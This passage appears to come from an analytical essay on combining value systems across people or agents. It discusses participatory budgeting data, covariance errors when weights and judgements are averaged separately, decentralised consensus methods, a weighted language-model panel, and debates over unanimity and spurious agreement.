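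For each district, the researchers found the affordable sets of proposals that no other affordable set could beat on votes or value alignment without doing worse on the other measure. From these they chose the set with the highest product of total votes and total alignment. In Barcelona, the chosen sets had on average 98.3% of the highest possible vote total and 96.6% of the highest possible alignment. In Warsaw, the averages were 97.3% and 96.5%.

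In Sants, the only district where the researchers report the city's actual choices, most of the improvement on those choices came from better use of the money. Barcelona had funded proposals there in order of votes, skipping any it could no longer afford. The five winners had 60% of the highest possible vote total and 24% of the highest possible alignment. Choosing the affordable set with the most votes, without considering values, would have raised these figures to 100% and 87%. Considering values as well replaced only one proposal, a traffic-calming "superblock", with a pedestrianisation scheme. This raised alignment to 91% and lowered the vote total by 2%.

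The study has no data on what non-voters wanted, so it can't support the claim by Abia Alonso and colleagues that the compromise also satisfied non-voters. The researchers assume that the elected government's priorities represent this group.

The study's list of proposals shows a difficulty for judgement-based aggregation, although the study uses a single value system for each city and so doesn't test ways of combining several. Of the 11 Sants proposals the researchers describe, five promote only social welfare, three only sport, two only ecology, and one both ecology and equality. They therefore have only four different sets of judgements, for ten values. At any finite *p*, judgement-based aggregation would count disagreement about the weight of social welfare five times. The combined weight of housing, education, security and three other values could be divided among them in any way without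 changing any score. A proposal with no chance of being funded would also count as much as the most popular one.

Dividing a proposal also affects the results, as Serramia and his co-authors acknowledge. They assume that no two proposals could sensibly be combined into one. In Sants, a pedestrianisation scheme costing €400,000 has an alignment of 0.195. If it were split into two schemes costing €200,000 each, their total alignment would be 0.39 for the same money. Weighting each proposal by its cost would remove this advantage, including in judgement-based aggregation.

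For lists that grow during the process, the researchers prefer a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. It looks for a set of proposals whose total votes and total alignment are in nearly the same proportion as the highest possible totals for each. They chose it because, under it, better proposals should lead to better results. But the city applies the rule after it has its value weights, so the rule can't stop a new proposal from changing weights fitted to the list.

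### A panel of language models

A system that answers new questions has no fixed list of actions, so the advice is to combine weights. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) do this in *VACS* for a panel of four language models. They use each model's earlier reasoning to estimate how much weight it gives to five values, including conciseness and safety, and then take the mean across the models, which is value-weight aggregation at *p* = 2. The system uses the same scoring function for each value whichever model is answering, so the mean weights would also be optimal for judgement-based aggregation, whatever the list of answers.

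However, the system doesn't use the mean weights to score answers. It uses them to help decide how much each model's vote counts. It multiplies a model's past accuracy by a factor that falls as the model's weights move away from the mean, and a further step adjusts for the coalitions that models could form. If *W* is the model's list of weights and $\bar W$ is the mean, the factor is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i W_i \ln \frac{W_i}{\bar W_i}\right)$$

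For the three people in the transport example, it would be 0.91 for the resident, 0.67 for the shopkeeper and 0.54 for the neighbour. The neighbour, whose priorities are the most unusual, would therefore have the least influence, even on questions where her priorities made no difference to her answer.

On a set of mathematics problems, the full system answered 95.0% correctly. Accuracy fell to 90.5% when the researchers gave every model uniform weights, and also when they replaced the weighted vote with a majority vote. But the weights also determine which safety checks apply to each model, so the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Zhang and his co-authors didn't try any other way of combining the weights. They created the models' different priorities by giving each model a role, and assumed that these priorities were stable. They acknowledge that a model's behaviour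 can change with the prompt and the context, so the mean of the panel's past weights may be out of date when a new question arrives.

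## When agents disagree about what a value implies

So far, the agents have mostly shared one set of value judgements and differed only in their weights. Real groups also disagree about what a value implies. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both consider security the most important value, but one wants widespread gun ownership so that people can protect themselves, while the other wants strict gun control to reduce gun violence.

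Suppose a gun owner and a gun-control supporter each give security a weight of 0.8 and freedom a weight of 0.2. They agree that letting people carry guns promotes freedom, with a judgement of 0.5. Under security, the gun owner judges it at 1 and the gun-control supporter at −1. The overall score is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 for the gun owner and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.70 for the gun-control supporter.

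Lera-Leri and colleagues allow for personal judgements like these, but combine them separately from the preferences over values. With *p* = 2 in both steps, the consensus uses the two people's mean weights (0.8 for security and 0.2 for freedom) and mean judgements (0 for security and 0.5 for freedom), which gives a score of 0.10. Security has most of the weight but adds nothing to the score, so the consensus on guns depends entirely on freedom, which matters little to either person. Abia Alonso (2025) objects to this loss of meaning.

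Separate averaging distorts the reasons behind the score here, but the score of 0.10 is still right because it is exactly the mean of 0.90 and −0.70. It can also distort the score, but only when people differ in their weights as well as their judgements.

### The missing covariance

Let $w_{ki}$ be agent *k*'s weight for value *i* and $g_{ki}$ the same agent's judgement of some action under that value. A bar marks the group's mean. Writing each number as the mean plus a deviation, and multiplying, gives

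$$w_{ki}\,g_{ki} = \bar w_i\,\bar g_i + \bar w_i\,(g_{ki}-\bar g_i) + \bar g_i\,(w_{ki}-\bar w_i) + (w_{ki}-\bar w_i)(g_{ki}-\bar g_i)$$

Averaging over the agents removes the two middle terms, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average of the last term is the covariance between the weights and the judgements. Adding up the values then gives the group's mean action judgement:

$$\bar u(a) = \bar w\cdot\bar g(a) + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(a)$$

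Averaging weights and judgements separately leaves out the second part, the covariance. The covariance is positive if the people who care most about a value also judge the action most favourably under it, and negative if they judge it least favourably. It is zero if everyone has the same weights, as in the gun example, or the same judgements, which is why the mean weights worked so well when people shared the same judgements.

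Suppose a town is considering closing its old market square to cars. A historian expects the closure to show off the old buildings but ruin the shops. A trader expects it to bring in customers, but thinks the crowds will damage the buildings.

| | Weight: heritage | Weight: trade | Judgement: heritage | Judgement: trade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.26 |
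| Trader | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| **Averaged separately** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **−0.30** |

Both people approve of the plan, and the consensus rejects it. On each value, the weights are 0.4 from their mean and the judgements 0.7 from theirs, always in the same direction, so each covariance is 0.28. Adding both to −0.30 gives back 0.26. (Whether losing a unanimous verdict like this is a fault is a further question, since the two people approve for contradictory reasons.)

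Different weights can't correct the result, because averaging the judgements has already removed the information needed to do so. Both averaged judgements are −0.3, so any weights that sum to 1 give a score of −0.3.

Changing *p* doesn't solve the problem either. With *p* = ∞, the mid-range of each pair of judgements is also −0.3. With *p* = 1, any number from −1 to 0.4 is a median of the two judgements, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. Larger groups can get worse results. Suppose three people each give a weight of 0.8 to a different value and 0.1 to each of the other two. Each judges a plan at 1 under their favourite value and −1 under the others, so each person's score for the plan is 0.6. Under every value, two of the three judgements are −1, so the median is −1. The *p* = 1 consensus score is therefore −1, the lowest possible, even though all three people support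 the plan.

### Four friends and twelve countries

Reversals like these occur only when people's weights and judgements correspond closely. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. The friends judge each option from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. The first friend gives the private car a 7 for every value, and the fourth gives it a 1. The second thinks he drives badly, so he gives the car only 3 for safety, the value he weights most.

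The paper gives the weights and judgements but not the overall scores, which are:

| | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| Friend 2 | 3.60 | 4.40 |
| Friend 3 | 2.10 | 5.30 |
| Friend 4 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| **Mean of the scores** | **3.43** | **4.43** |
| **Weights and judgements averaged separately** | **3.54** | **4.28** |

The mean weights are 0.35 for power, 0.275 for tradition and 0.375 for safety. The mean judgements, in the same order, are 4, 3 and 3.5 for the private car, and 4, 5 and 4 for car sharing. Car sharing scores higher under both methods, but separate averaging cuts its lead from 1.00 to 0.74. Safety contributes most to the error. The first friend thinks the private car is perfectly safe but gives safety a weight of only 0.2, and separate averaging counts his judgement of 7 as if he cared about safety as much as the average friend.

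He judges each option the same under every value, so he could move all his weight to tradition without changing either of his own scores. Oddly, this would still lower the private car's separately averaged score from 3.54 to 3.41.

In some data, the estimation method ties weights to judgements. The Dutch energy study uses the marks showing which values are relevant to which options both as value judgements and to determine each value's score. Someone who considers cooperation relevant to a favourite option therefore gets a higher score for cooperation. This tends to make the covariance between weights and judgements positive, so averaging them separately will tend to understate how well people's values support the options they chose.

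Separate averaging is unsafe in general, but it did almost no harm in the European survey data. Lera-Leri and colleagues list the weights and judgements of 12 countries for religiosity and permissiveness. The mean of the countries' scores for divorce is 0.312, and separate averaging gives 0.308. For same-sex parenting, the figures are 0.124 and 0.121. The covariances between weights and judgements for divorce are −0.037 for religiosity and 0.041 for permissiveness. They almost cancel out because religious and non-religious people alike tend to judge divorce less favourably in the more religious countries. With only two values, the error depends on how the difference between the two judgements varies with the weights, and this difference varies little.

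### Weighting the judgements

When *p* = 2, a group can avoid the error by letting people's judgements under a value count in proportion to how much they care about it:

$$g^*_i(a) = \frac{\sum_k w_{ki}\,g_{ki}(a)}{\sum_k w_{ki}}$$

Multiplying $g^*_i$ by the mean weight of the value gives the mean of the agents' own products of weight and judgement. Combining the mean weights with these new judgements therefore gives every action the mean of the agents' scores for it. In the market square example, the new judgement is 0.26 under both values, and the overall score is also 0.26.

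This is one way to carry out Abia Alonso's suggestion that judgement-based aggregation could work without shared judgements, as long as every agent's overall scores can be compared. When the gaps are squared, the weighted judgements produce the mean scores, which are the best possible.

But they don't produce reasons that everybody can accept. The historian still thinks the plan would ruin trade, and the trader thinks it would damage the buildings, but their consensus judgement is that it would be mildly good for both trade and the buildings. In the gun example, the two weights for security are equal, so the weighted judgement is still 0. Matching scores is also weaker evidence about priorities than it was before, because a group that can choose its judgements as well as its weights can use each action's mean score as the judgement under every value, and then any weights will fit.

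### Imposing one meaning

Abia Alonso's solution is to give all agents the same value judgements. He argues that people with different political views often hold the same core values and only rank them differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly assume that some shared meaning represents everyone's intuitions "to an acceptable degree". They point to medicine, where values such as autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings. Shared meanings also make the agents' value systems easier to compare, because a weight of 0.4 for safety means the same thing for everyone.

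If people actually disagree about what a value implies, however, the group has to override someone's interpretation. Suppose it adopts the gun-control supporter's judgement that carrying guns scores −1 on security. The gun owner's score for carrying guns then falls from 0.90 to −0.70, because his strong concern for security, which was his reason for supporting guns, now counts against them.

Abia and colleagues nevertheless recommend shared judgements when views are opposed and personal judgements when the differences are small. The final version of their paper, by Abia Alonso and colleagues, adds that people would first have to agree on a common definition, and suggests that discussion might help. The advice makes sense with that condition, but reaching that agreement is then most of the task, and no aggregation formula can do it.

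A group can at least measure how far a shared meaning of a value departs from its members' own. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* defines the coherence of a shared meaning as the fraction of comparisons on which it matches a person's own, averaged over everyone in the group. Suppose two people disagree about whether allowing or banning guns better serves security, and this is the only comparison. Any shared meaning of security that favours one option matches only one of them, so its coherence is 0.5.

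In that study's tests, the learned meanings had a coherence of 0.95 to 0.97 in a firefighting simulation and 0.75 to 0.89 in a driving simulation. But the researchers had given all the simulated agents the same meanings. The tests therefore measure how well the algorithm can recover a shared meaning and are not evidence that people have one.

### Splitting a value

A less drastic remedy is to treat the two meanings as two values. Abia Alonso suggests replacing security with private security and collective security. Everyone might then agree that carrying guns promotes the first and demotes the second. The gun owner would give private security a weight of 0.8, and the gun-control supporter would give collective security the same weight. Their scores would still be 0.90 and −0.70, and the mean weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would give the same consensus score as before, 0.10. But the consensus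 would now show a conflict between two kinds of security instead of a single value that carrying guns neither promotes nor demotes.

Splitting values can always remove the covariance in principle. If every agent gets a private copy of every value, nobody else puts any weight on that copy, so all the agents can share its judgements. In the market square example, the four copies have mean weights of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45 and judgements of 0.4, −1, −1 and 0.4, so the weighted sum is 0.26. But with 876 people and five values, this would produce 4,380 values, little more than a list of everyone's opinions. To be useful, a split has to divide values into a few meanings that many people share.

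A new label also helps only when the disagreement is about meaning. A gun-control supporter may care as much about private security as a gun owner does, but believe that keeping a gun at home makes its owner less safe. The two then mean the same thing by private security and disagree about the facts. The historian and the trader likewise seem to mean the same things by heritage and trade, but they expect different results from closing the square.

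The choice of *p* also matters here, because at *p* = 1 splitting a value into narrower ones can leave a widely shared concern with no weight. This happened when the environment was split into air quality, wildlife and climate.

### Leaving a value out

Abia and colleagues also consider dropping values whose meaning is too disputed. The group would measure how much people's judgements differ, for instance by their variance, and leave out of the consensus any value for which the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

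In the gun example, the variance of the judgements under security is 1, the highest possible on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing security leaves only freedom, and if the group rescales the weights to sum to 1, the score for carrying guns rises from 0.10 to 0.50. An evenly divided group would appear to support guns quite strongly, because it has ignored the value that both people care about most. In the market square example, both values have a variance of 0.49, so a threshold below that would leave the consensus with no values.

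Dropping a contested value works better when the value is minor and only makes the result less clear. A threshold based on variance alone doesn't separate minor values from important ones, because it ignores how much weight people give each value. A group could multiply the variance by the mean weight to measure how much is at stake, but the disputes that scored highest would be the ones it most needed to include. The group could also drop a value for certain actions only, since people who disagree about what security implies for guns may still agree about what it implies for street lighting.

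### Forming several agreements

If no single meaning is acceptable to the whole group, it can accept more than one consensus. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose a decentralised method for this, in which agents exchange information with one another instead of sending everything to a central computer. Each agent begins with its own weights, its own table of value judgements, and a tolerance for differences in each. Two agents form a link if both their weights and their tables are close enough to satisfy the stricter of their tolerances for each.

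The agents then adjust their positions in small steps. If $X_i(t)$ is agent *i*'s table of judgements after *t* steps, the next one is

$$X_i(t+1) = P\Big[X_i(t) + \varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}\big(X_j(t)-X_i(t)\big) + \alpha(t)\,\nabla u_i\big(X_i(t)\big)\Big]$$

The sum moves the agent towards its current neighbours, $N_i(t)$, and the last term pulls it back towards its original table. The function $u_i$ measures closeness to that table, and its gradient $\nabla u_i$ points in the direction that increases closeness fastest. If a result falls outside the permitted scale, *P* replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The agent updates its weights separately in the same way. After each step, the method checks which links still satisfy the tolerances.

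The pull towards each agent's original position, $\alpha(t)$, fades over time, so agents who remain connected end up with the same value system. Each connected set of agents forms a group, and the value system it agrees on maximises the members' total closeness under the formula described earlier, which divides each gap by 1 minus the agent's weight and squares the result.

The researchers tested the method on the Dutch consultation and the European Values Study. The data didn't include how far anybody was willing to compromise. The researchers gave everybody the same tolerances, which they took from the distances between all pairs of participants. With the tolerance set at the first quartile, for example, a quarter of all pairs are closer together than the tolerance. The last two columns of the table give the average distance between members of the same group.

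| Test | Tolerance | Groups | Distance between judgements | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 876 participants | First quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| | Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| | Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| | Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| 36 countries | First quartile | 11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| | Median | 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| | Third quartile | 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

For the Dutch data, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the eight groups, which fit people nearly as well as the 45. The groups' priorities differ so much that becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country is the best of the six options for one group and the worst for another. The researchers suggest that a government could offer different policies in different areas if the groups were concentrated geographically. Many decisions don't allow this, because a country has one gun law and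 a town has one market square. For these decisions, several agreements describe the disagreement well, but somebody still has to combine them or choose between them.

(The paper says that the more religious of the two groups of countries judges divorce and same-sex parenting more favourably. The labels are probably the wrong way round. In the figures from Lera-Leri and colleagues, Georgia, where religion is important to 94% of people, has negative judgements throughout, and Denmark, at 24%, has positive ones.)

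### Does the method minimise decision divergence?

The claim that the tolerances implement minimal decision divergence depends on how tightly closeness in weights and judgements limits differences in scores. If a group has weights *w* and judgements *g*, then

$$|u_k(a)-u(a)| \le \sum_i |w_{ki}-w_i| + \max_i |g_{ki}(a)-g_i(a)|$$

The first part covers the change in weights, and the second covers the change in judgements. For the two groups of countries, the average weight distance is 0.16 and the average judgement distance is 0.52. With two values, these distances guarantee only that two scores are within about 0.75 of each other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

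Limiting how far apart the scores in a group can be also does not ensure that its members would make the same decisions. A friend who scores the private car at 4.1 and car sharing at 4.0 could join a group that scores them at 4.0 and 4.1, although the friend would choose the private car and the group would choose car sharing. Conversely, the historian and the trader agree completely about the square, but their weights are 1.13 apart and their judgements 1.98 apart, so any tight tolerance would put them in different groups.

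The published update rule doesn't fully enforce the tolerances, either. The paper's definition requires a group's agreement to be within each member's tolerance of that member's original value system. But the rule compares the agents' current positions with each other, and these get closer as the agents move. Suppose four people have the same weights and differ only on one judgement, which they put at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each has a tolerance of 0.5. Neighbours are 0.4 apart, which is within the tolerance, so all four are linked in a chain and, with small steps, settle on the mean, 0. The two people at the ends have then moved by 0.6, which exceeds their tolerance.

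The reported improvements are also hard to interpret because the researchers measure success by the same closeness that the method maximises. Even with everyone in one group, no other single consensus could have a higher total. Allowing more groups is then almost guaranteed to improve the fit, since 876 groups of one person each would fit perfectly. The comparison includes the older method only at its utilitarian and egalitarian settings, *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞. It leaves out *p* = 2, the closest comparison for a measure that uses squared gaps.

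The egalitarian result shows that this measure has little to do with decisions. In the Dutch data, every judgement is 0 or 1. At *p* = ∞, any entry on which at least two people differ becomes 0.5, so everyone is equally far from it. The closeness scores for the judgements therefore fall in a narrow range, from −12.33 to −8. A table full of 0.5s would be little help in choosing an energy policy, even though the result looks fair.

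The 12 countries listed by Lera-Leri and colleagues allow a more direct test. If the countries' tolerances were loose enough, all 12 would form one group. The next table compares the countries' own scores with those under the resulting agreement, which neither paper reports.

| | Countries in favour | Mean score | Averaged separately | Decentralised agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 11 of 12 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
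| Same-sex parenting | 9 of 12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.40 |

The agreement's score for divorce is negative, meaning opposition, although Georgia is the only country with a negative score. This happens because the formula divides by 1 minus the weight. Georgia gives religiosity a weight of 0.94, so the formula multiplies its squared gaps on religiosity by 278, compared with less than 3 for Spain. The agreement's weight for religiosity is 0.73, though ten of the 12 countries give it 0.40 or less. Using the full set of 36 countries would reduce Georgia's influence, and tighter tolerances would put it in a different group from most of the others. But when very different agents share a group, the method can be much worse at preserving their decisions than the simple averages it is meant to improve on.

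The same division can also help by giving people more say over the meaning of the values they care about, much as the weighted judgements do. For the four friends, a single agreement would score the private car at 3.39 and car sharing at 4.47, which is closer to the mean scores than separate averaging gets. It would also score the market square plan at 0.38, which counts as approval. But when weights are near 1, the formula greatly exaggerates this influence.

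A better test would compare choices. The reinforcement-learning study of societies' value systems measures the share of comparisons in which a member and the member's group rank two courses of action differently. Its "representativeness" score is 1 minus the average of this share. The method also rewards solutions whose groups differ from each other in their choices, which discourages splitting agents into more groups merely to improve the fit. In the study's driving simulation, 28 agents had 14 different value systems, and the method represented them with four to six groups at a representativeness of 0.91. An existing algorithm, adapted for the comparison, used more groups but reached only 0.89.

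Those agents were simulated and attached the same meanings to the values, but the measure requires neither condition. Each Dutch participant had already divided 100 points among six energy options, which make 15 pairs. For each participant, one could count the pairs that their points and their group's agreement put in the same order. These counts would show directly whether the eight groups decide as their members do.

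## Unanimous verdicts and the reasons behind them

The resident, the neighbour and the shopkeeper disagree about a great deal, but they all prefer the tram line to the wider road, the resident by 0.75, the shopkeeper by 0.51 and the neighbour by 0.06. A consensus that put the road first would be hard to defend to any of them. Unanimity over actions, which economists call the Pareto condition, requires the consensus to rank one action above another whenever every agent does. Neither way of combining value systems has this requirement built in, so it is an independent test of both.

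### Which weights keep a unanimous verdict

Suppose the agents share their value judgements and all prefer action *a* to action *b*. If $d = g(a) - g(b)$ is the list of differences between the two actions' judgements, then agent *k* prefers *a* by $w_k \cdot d$, which is positive for everyone. Now let the consensus be any weighted average of the agents' weights, with influences $\lambda_k$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. Then

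$$w \cdot d = \Big(\sum_k \lambda_k w_k\Big) \cdot d = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(w_k \cdot d) > 0$$

so the consensus prefers *a* as well. The mean is one such average, and the tram's lead under the mean weights is 0.44, the mean of the three leads. The proof also covers approval, since approving of an action means preferring it to one that scores zero.

Conversely, if the consensus weights are not a weighted average of the agents' weights, the consensus rejects some possible action that every agent approves. The weighted averages form a convex shape whose corners are agents' weights, and a flat surface can always separate such a shape from a point outside it. So there is a list of numbers *c* and a threshold *t* such that $w_k \cdot c > t$ for every agent and $w \cdot c < t$ for the consensus. Because weights sum to 1, subtracting *t* from every entry of *c* lowers each of these scores by *t*,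 which makes the agents' scores positive and the consensus score negative. Shrinking the list until its entries fit between −1 and 1 turns it into the value judgements of an action.

This is a simple relative of a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) summarises the theorem as saying that if people agree about probabilities and the group respects unanimity, the group's utility must be a linear combination of the individuals' utilities.

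Passing the test is only weak evidence for a consensus, and less informative than failing it, because the resident's own weights would pass, and so would the shopkeeper's.

### Value weights at *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞

Value-weight aggregation can fail at *p* = 1. Suppose three agents judge an open-air festival that helps jobs and culture a little, ruins the quiet and brings the community together.

| | Jobs | Culture | Quiet | Community | Festival's score |
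|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgement of the festival** | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | |
| First agent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Second agent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Third agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| **A consensus at *p* = 1** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

All four medians are 0.2, which leaves another 0.2 to distribute, and many ways of distributing it are tied. The weights in the last row are one of them, with a total distance of 0.8. Each agent gives quiet and community equal weight, so the two cancel out, but this consensus gives them different weights. The formula handles each value separately, so it can't account for that pattern.

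The mean weights (about 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.23) are also among the tied answers here, and so are four equal weights. Both approve of the festival, so a good tie-breaking rule would solve the problem. That isn't always so. Take three other people and a large arena:

| | Jobs | Culture | Quiet | Community | Arena's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgement of the arena** | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | |
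| First agent | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Second agent | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Third agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| **The consensus at *p* = 1** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.025 |

This time the medians already sum to 1, so the consensus is unique. Everyone narrowly approves of the arena, but the consensus narrowly rejects it. Values of *p* only slightly above 1 give the same verdict and nearly the same weights.

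The failure at *p* = ∞ can occur with the original transport group. Their widest disagreement fixes the weight of mobility at 0.475, and one of the tied answers gives the environment a weight of 0.1 and thrift a weight of 0.425. Suppose a park scores 0.7 on the environment, −0.3 on thrift and 0 on mobility. All three members score the park positively (the resident at 0.275, the neighbour at 0.07 and the shopkeeper at 0.015), but this consensus scores it at about −0.06.

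### Judgement-based aggregation can fail too

A method that compares scores can undo a unanimous verdict because the group's scores have to come from one set of weights. If the group could choose the best score for each action separately, an action that everyone prefers would keep its lead, because raising everybody's score for an action raises the median, the mean and the mid-range.

Suppose the three people in the arena example judge 13 proposals instead of one. These are the arena and 12 small projects, three for each value, that score 1 on that value and 0 on the rest. Such a list is realistic, since most of the Sants proposals promoted only one value. An agent's score for a small project is the weight the agent gives to the value that project promotes. At *p* = 1, the small projects therefore pull the consensus towards the median weights, and one arena isn't enough to pull it away.

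We can check this by moving the weights away from 0.25 each and calling the total size of the changes *s*. The distance on the small projects rises by at least 3*s*. The arena's score can change by at most 0.95*s*, because its judgements span 1.9 and the changes sum to zero, so the distance on the arena can fall by at most 3 × 0.95*s* = 2.85*s*. Every move therefore increases the total distance, which makes equal weights the unique consensus. They reject the arena, a project *on the list* that all three people approve of. The mean weights would approve of it, but their total distance is 3.22, compared with 3.12 for equal weights.

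The failures can be much larger for projects that are not on the list. In the earlier example of ten like-minded residents and a single project, the tram, the neighbour's weights are a perfect consensus for any *p*. But those weights score the wider road at 0.29, while all ten residents score it at −0.40. Even *p* = 2 is safe only if the group chooses the mean from the tied answers.

Both methods can avoid all of this if they are restricted to weighted averages of the members' weights. The group would then choose the influences $\lambda_k$ instead of the weights, and accept a somewhat larger distance when the unrestricted optimum isn't such an average. But the proofs that members can't gain by lying at *p* = 1 don't cover the restricted version.

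### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Respecting unanimity is less obviously right when people also have their own value judgements. The historian and the trader both wanted to close the market square to cars, and averaging their weights separately from their judgements reversed that verdict. But each supported the closure for reasons that the other thought false.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, describes a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and end a way of life it considers backward, which it would welcome. The other expects only a little extra convenience, and would hate to see the old way of life disappear. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin claims that this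 unanimity carries no normative weight, and that an international organisation shouldn't base its case for funding the bridge on it.

His argument starts from three premises about an observer who decides on the group's behalf:

- The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
- People's preferences are not, taken by themselves, such a reason.
- The observer may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them.

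The second and third premises imply that the observer's reasons must come from the members' reasons. If those reasons conflict, the observer would need a further principle to choose between them, which the third premise rules out. The shared preference therefore doesn't bind the observer. It doesn't follow that the observer should prefer the opposite, and Mongin doesn't say so, so his argument doesn't support the score of −0.30 that separate averaging produced for the market square. A city that adopts an aggregation formula has in effect given up the third premise, because the formula is a principle for weighing conflicting reasons, and the city has to defend that formula on other grounds.

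The bridge case depends on two disagreements that cancel out. Let *E* be the event that the foreign influence is strong, and suppose one option leads to outcome *c* if *E* happens and *c′* if it doesn't, while the other option does the reverse. The difference in expected utility between the options is

$$\big[P(E) - P(\text{not } E)\big] \times \big[U(c) - U(c')\big]$$

An agent who thinks *E* likely and prefers *c* gets a positive number. So does an agent who thinks *E* unlikely and prefers *c′*, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

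Mongin also gives a version without uncertainty, which is closer to disagreement about value weights. Everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life to end but regret that the poor will be more comfortable, since better-off people will demand a say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want and regret the opposite effects. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it regrets, so both support the bridge.

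In a value system, the bridge could score 1 on modernisation and comfort, and −1 on tradition and political order. The cynics give modernisation a weight of 0.6 and political order 0.4. The sentimentalists give comfort 0.6 and tradition 0.4. The bridge scores 0.20 under each group's weights and under the mean weights. The two groups share every value judgement but give weight to entirely different values. Agents can therefore share value judgements and still reach the same verdict for different reasons. The proof that weighted averages respect unanimity applies to this spurious unanimity as well as to the genuine kind.

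### When even the reasons agree

An obvious repair is to respect unanimity only when people also agree on the reasons. For decisions under uncertainty, this means they must agree on both which outcome is better and which event is more probable. Mongin rejects this rule, using an example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones.

Two people each draw a ball, look at it, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew black thinks the other person probably did too, which would make the number zero, so they answer "even". Someone who drew white thinks the other person probably drew black, which would make the number one, so they answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and their unanimous answer is certainly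 wrong.

The example depends on people having private information that they haven't exchanged. Once they hear each other's answers, both switch to "even" and the problem disappears. Value judgements often include private information, such as what a trader knows about customers, so it makes sense for members to share it before anyone combines their judgements. The urn example is no reason to overrule people who have already done so.

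### The case for respecting the choice anyway

Mongin's second premise is the easiest to dispute. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, defends unanimity for people deciding about their own interests. Suppose two partners consider an investment that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. But averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each event and a 25% chance of success, which clearly favours investing.

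Anyone who insisted on the investment would have to tell both partners that they ought to believe something neither of them believes. Nehring offers two replies. The pluralist reply is that reasonable people can disagree even when they have the same information, so their disagreement doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. The liberal reply is that people may be mistaken, but they have a right to make mistakes in matters of self-interest. In *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l'économie du bien-être* (2008), Mongin criticised the economist Wolfelsperger's attempt to justify economists' use of the Pareto principle by appealing to liberal philosophy.

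Nehring thinks that neither reply is convincing when the group is responsible for somebody else. Suppose the partners are trustees managing a child's money. Their own wishes no longer matter in themselves, and their opinions serve only as evidence. If the evidence about each event is separate, it shouldn't matter which trustee is optimistic about which event, and 25% may be the best estimate available. Nehring admits the awkward consequence that a single trustee with either partner's beliefs should decline, but the two together should invest, although neither has any information the other lacks.

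Others defend unanimous choices by pointing to trade and political compromise. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, cites Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who know their aims differ but both prefer a national health plan that prohibits abortion to no plan at all. Dismissing such agreements would mean dismissing much of democratic politics. Metschl also notes that people may insist on their joint choice even when they know it rests on radically different beliefs and values.

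This suggests separating differences in aims from disagreements about facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is 90% sure of winning, though they can't both be right. In Dietrich's numerical version, the duel has an expected utility of 0.10 for one gentleman and 0.85 for the other, compared with zero for not fighting. Averaging their utilities and probabilities separately gives the duel an expected utility of −0.75, and here overruling their agreement to fight seems sensible.

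Levi proposed a test for such cases, in which a preference is robust if each person would keep it after adopting anybody else's beliefs. If we apply the test to value judgements, the preference for closing the market square fails. With the trader's judgements, the historian's score for closing it would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.86 instead of 0.26. The trader's score would also be −0.86 with the historian's judgements. So if either of them is right about the effects on both heritage and trade, the other is badly wrong about what his own values imply.

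Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, is more sympathetic to voluntary trades between people with different beliefs, and requires only that some common belief could support everyone's preference. One counterpart for value judgements would require that some mixture of the members' judgements exists under which they all still approve. The market square fails this milder test too, because the historian and the trader would each approve only if their own judgements made up at least 77% of the mixture.

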